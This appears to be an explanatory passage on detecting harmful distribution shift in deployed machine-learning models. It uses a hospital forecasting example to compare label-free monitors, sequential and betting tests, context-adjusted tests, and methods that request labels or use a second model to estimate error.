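With enough data, a test can detect a change that is too small to matter. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9% becomes statistically significant with about 370,000 cases from before the fall and as many from after it. The hospital would need ten years to collect each set, but a large website might collect one in a day.

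Heinrichs therefore asks the user for the largest deviation Δ that is acceptable. The monitor fits a smooth curve to the measurements and raises an alarm only if

|curve − baseline| > Δ + margin for noise.

The margin accounts for correlation because it depends on the long-run variance. It also allows for the largest random deviation over the whole monitoring period, so repeated tests need no separate correction. If the hospital's baseline is 0.10, Δ is 0.03 and the margin is 0.02, an alarm is raised only if the score is above 0.15 or below 0.05.

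In the simulation with constant quality, this method raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, while a t-test exceeded 5% even with a Bonferroni correction. The guarantee is only approximate for limited data and assumes that quality changes smoothly, though the method also worked when quality fell abruptly.

Choosing Δ is harder for the hospital, because it knows what loss of accuracy it can accept but would be monitoring disagreement. Heinrichs also ran the method on classifiers' confidence, using artificial data on which the best possible accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. The change was clearer in accuracy than in confidence for the two models that weren't retrained, but clearer in confidence for a network that kept learning. So a given change in the score doesn't correspond to a fixed change in accuracy, and a small Δ for disagreement doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

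### Adjusting for context

A hospital that expects more flu patients in winter can check whether disagreement has changed more than the extra flu cases explain. Suppose average disagreement is 0.20 for flu patients and 0.08 for everyone else. In summer, 5% of patients have flu, so the overall average is 0.086. In winter, 25% do, and the average rises to 0.11. In another summer, a new laboratory test raises disagreement among the other patients from 0.08 to 0.10, which brings the overall average to 0.105. A monitor that tracks only the overall average would react to these two changes in much the same way, but one that tracks each group separately would react only to the second.

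Cobb and Van Looveren generalize this to contexts that don't fall into neat groups, such as the time of day or the weather. Their test works as follows:

1. For each of a set of new cases, it gives weight to the old and new cases with a similar context.
2. It measures how much the weighted old and new cases differ, and averages the result over the contexts that occur in the new data.
3. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, it repeatedly relabels cases as old or new. The probability of the label "new" depends on the context, so a case from a winter day is more likely to get it if the new data come from winter.

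They first tested this on simulated data in which the new cases covered a narrower range of contexts than the old ones. Even a slight narrowing made ordinary tests raise far too many false alarms, while their test kept false alarms at the chosen rate. A simpler approach, which picks old cases to match the new contexts and then runs an ordinary test, also controlled false alarms well but was worse at detecting real changes.

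A harder experiment on ImageNet used the model's own prediction as the context. The model sorted photos into six broad classes, and the new batch contained photos from only some of them. The context-aware test again kept its false-alarm rate, but the simpler approach didn't. When the photos within one or two of the six classes changed, the context-aware test detected the change better than an ordinary test, and the two were equally good when three or more classes changed.

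The test can't detect a change that the context explains, even if the change is harmful. A monitor that treats age as context would, by design, miss the loss of accuracy that the geriatric ward causes. The method also needs old cases from every context that occurs in the new data, so it doesn't work for a kind of patient the hospital has never treated.

Cobb and Van Looveren suggest, but didn't test, using the model's uncertainty as context to separate familiar but ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. The hospital could similarly check whether members disagree more than they used to on patients with the same level of member uncertainty. But Abe and colleagues found that disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images once the members' own uncertainty was equal, so for large networks this adjustment could remove most of the signal.

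### Limiting false alarms over the whole deployment

A sequential test can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) developed one that needs labels only before deployment. They train a second model to estimate the deployed model's error on each input, then flag inputs whose estimated error exceeds a chosen cutoff. The estimates can be poor, as long as flagged inputs usually do have high errors. They note that any score correlated with error could replace the second model, so the hospital could use ensemble disagreement.

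Suppose that on old data the hospital flags 10% of patients, 8% with wrong forecasts and 2% with correct ones. Since deployment, it has flagged 20%. The test subtracts the 2% flagged despite correct forecasts on old data, which leaves 18%, and compares this with the old 8%. If the difference is larger than the allowance for sampling error, the test raises an alarm.

The limit on false alarms holds if the share of wrongly flagged patients never rises above its old level. Amoukou and colleagues found that violations of this assumption were small in their experiments, but a harmless change that makes members disagree would violate it. If the model predicts the additional 10% of flagged patients correctly, the alarm is false, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The hospital can't check this without labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution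 Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize monitors without labels in general because their guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to validate.

In their two largest experiments, Amoukou and colleagues used random forests on tabular data. They removed certain groups from the training data of four datasets and gradually brought them back after deployment. The test detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have found with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average estimated error instead of the flagged share detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

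They then trained models to predict income from US census data in each state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of alarms were false, but the test found just 48% of the harmful shifts. The version based on average error found 1%. The test needed an average of about 430 inputs to raise an alarm, or four days of inputs at the hospital. Any increase in error counted as harmful, however small, so some missed shifts may not have mattered.

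These tests also average over the whole period since deployment, which delays detection. Suppose the hospital's error rate is 8% for 300 days and then doubles to 16%. A month later, the average since deployment is only 8.7%. If the hospital tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the average takes 43 days to exceed that limit, even without allowing for sampling error. Restarting the test every few months would help, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

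### Betting against stability

Another kind of sequential test tracks the capital from a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, as in Hallberg Szabadváry's example of conformal blindness. If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A hospital that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

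The monitor could place these bets on disagreement scores, which don't require labels. But the guarantee assumes that the order of the patients carries no information, which isn't true if scores rise every winter. The monitor would also react to any harmless change that affected disagreement.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to tell drift from harmless change when labels are available. It runs one monitor on the inputs and another on how unusual each label is, given the model's prediction. When the input monitor detects a shift, WATCH estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the old cases to match. The label monitor then raises an alarm only if the reweighting doesn't explain the new data. An alarm points to real drift if the inputs haven't changed, but if they have, WATCH attributes it to a covariate shift too extreme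 to adapt to.

In a test of WATCH on medical spending data, the inputs were shifted after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless, and the model's prediction intervals contained the true value even more often than before. An ordinary betting monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH didn't. On CIFAR-10 images, a slight change in brightness triggered the ordinary monitor but not WATCH, which raised an alarm only at the strongest level, when 70% of the images had changed.

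WATCH also detected real drift much faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which tracks the error directly. The table gives average delays over 200 runs, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set to 1% for both methods.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

However, the two tests detect slightly different things. WATCH responds to any change that its weights don't explain, so it could raise an alarm at a real drift that improved the model's predictions. Its guarantee also depends on the weights being accurate.

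A less strict guarantee against false alarms allows faster detection. Prinster and colleagues also tried requiring an average of at least 20,000 inputs (200 days at the hospital) before a false alarm, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. The detection delay on the medical data fell from 116 inputs to 102. Either delay is about a day at the hospital, which hardly matters next to its 30-day wait for labels.

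*What Changed?* offers another way to identify the kind of drift. It points out that having labels isn't enough to identify real drift, because detectors that monitor errors, such as ADWIN, also raise alarms when only the inputs have changed. Its monitor calculates one statistic for a change in the inputs and another for a change in their relation to the labels. In 40 runs on synthetic streams, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drifts and always identified the kind correctly, although 40 runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 9%.

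### Requesting labels after an alarm

The hospital can also let a label-free monitor raise many alarms, then use labels to check each one. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses a single classifier's uncertainty to raise the alarms, but ensemble disagreement could be used instead. The monitor keeps a running average of the uncertainty and raises an alarm when the average rises by more than a bound set by Hoeffding's inequality.

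When the monitor suspects drift, it requests labels for equal numbers of cases from before and after the suspected drift. It trains one new classifier on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, then does the reverse with a second classifier. For comparison, it repeats the procedure with the cases shuffled. If either classifier's error differs clearly from the errors on shuffled data, the monitor confirms the drift.

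On four synthetic streams with two classes, Yu and colleagues measured precision (the share of alarms that were correct), averaged over a range of permitted delays. Their method scored between 0.52 and 0.92, using labels for 26% to 29% of the data. DDM, which had every label, scored between 0.37 and 0.79. MD3 scored at most 0.05. It had done far better in Sethi and Kantardzic's own experiments when they developed it, so the data and settings must matter a great deal.

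The table shows how the method performed on three real streams. None of its confirmed alarms was false.

| Stream | Drifts found | Average delay (inputs) | Accuracy | Accuracy without updates | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENET1 | 100% | 13 | 85% | 57% | 31% |
| Keystroke | 14% | 1.5 | 88% | 56% | 14% |
| Posture | 100% | 2,422 | 56% | 46% | 15% |

The method raised no false alarms, but it missed most of the drifts in the keystroke data. On the posture data, it took 2,422 inputs to detect the drifts, while a monitor that tested each feature separately took 406.

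The second stage can only reject alarms, so it can't find a drift that the first stage missed. On a synthetic stream in which P(Y|X) changed and P(X) didn't, the method used no labels and detected no drift, while DDM did very well. The first stage also has to be reasonably selective. Yu and colleagues tried a version that flagged a possible drift whenever any single feature changed, and on one stream it needed labels for 97% of the data.

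### How many labels a check needs

If the hospital wants to know only whether its model has become less accurate, it can compare the error rate on a random sample of new patients with the old rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, it needs about 110 labels if the rate has gone from 8% to 16%, and about 1,500 if it has gone from 8% to 10%. A sample of 110 will therefore usually detect a doubling of the error rate, but it can't rule out a smaller rise.

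A second model can make the labels go further. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the second model predicts the outcomes of unlabeled patients, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = disagreement on unlabeled patients + (true error − disagreement) on labeled patients.

Disagreement here is how often the deployed model differs from the second model. Suppose they differ on 12% of 1,000 unlabeled patients. Among 100 labeled patients, they differ on 11%, and the deployed model is wrong about 14%. The deployed model's estimated error rate is then 12 + (14 − 11) = 15%. If the second model is wrong about only 5 of the 100 labeled patients, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an estimate from the labeled patients alone.

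The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how disagreement relates to error. But a bad second model saves few labels. With two possible outcomes, the correction in parentheses comes entirely from patients the second model gets wrong, so it is noisy unless that model is accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust how much the estimate relies on the unlabeled data during monitoring. If a hospital had a model clearly better than its deployed one, it would presumably deploy the better model, unless that model was too slow or expensive for daily use.

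Regular labeling can also find drifts that leave disagreement unchanged, because it doesn't wait for an alarm. CDSeer labels a few inputs from each window, and it found both drifts in the router data this way. But few labels can mean many false alarms. On the six datasets in CDSeer's main comparison, Pham and colleagues used labels for less than 1% of the data, and between 15% and 71% of the alarms were correct. The true times of the drifts were unknown for three of the datasets, so they checked those alarms against the alarms of an error monitor.
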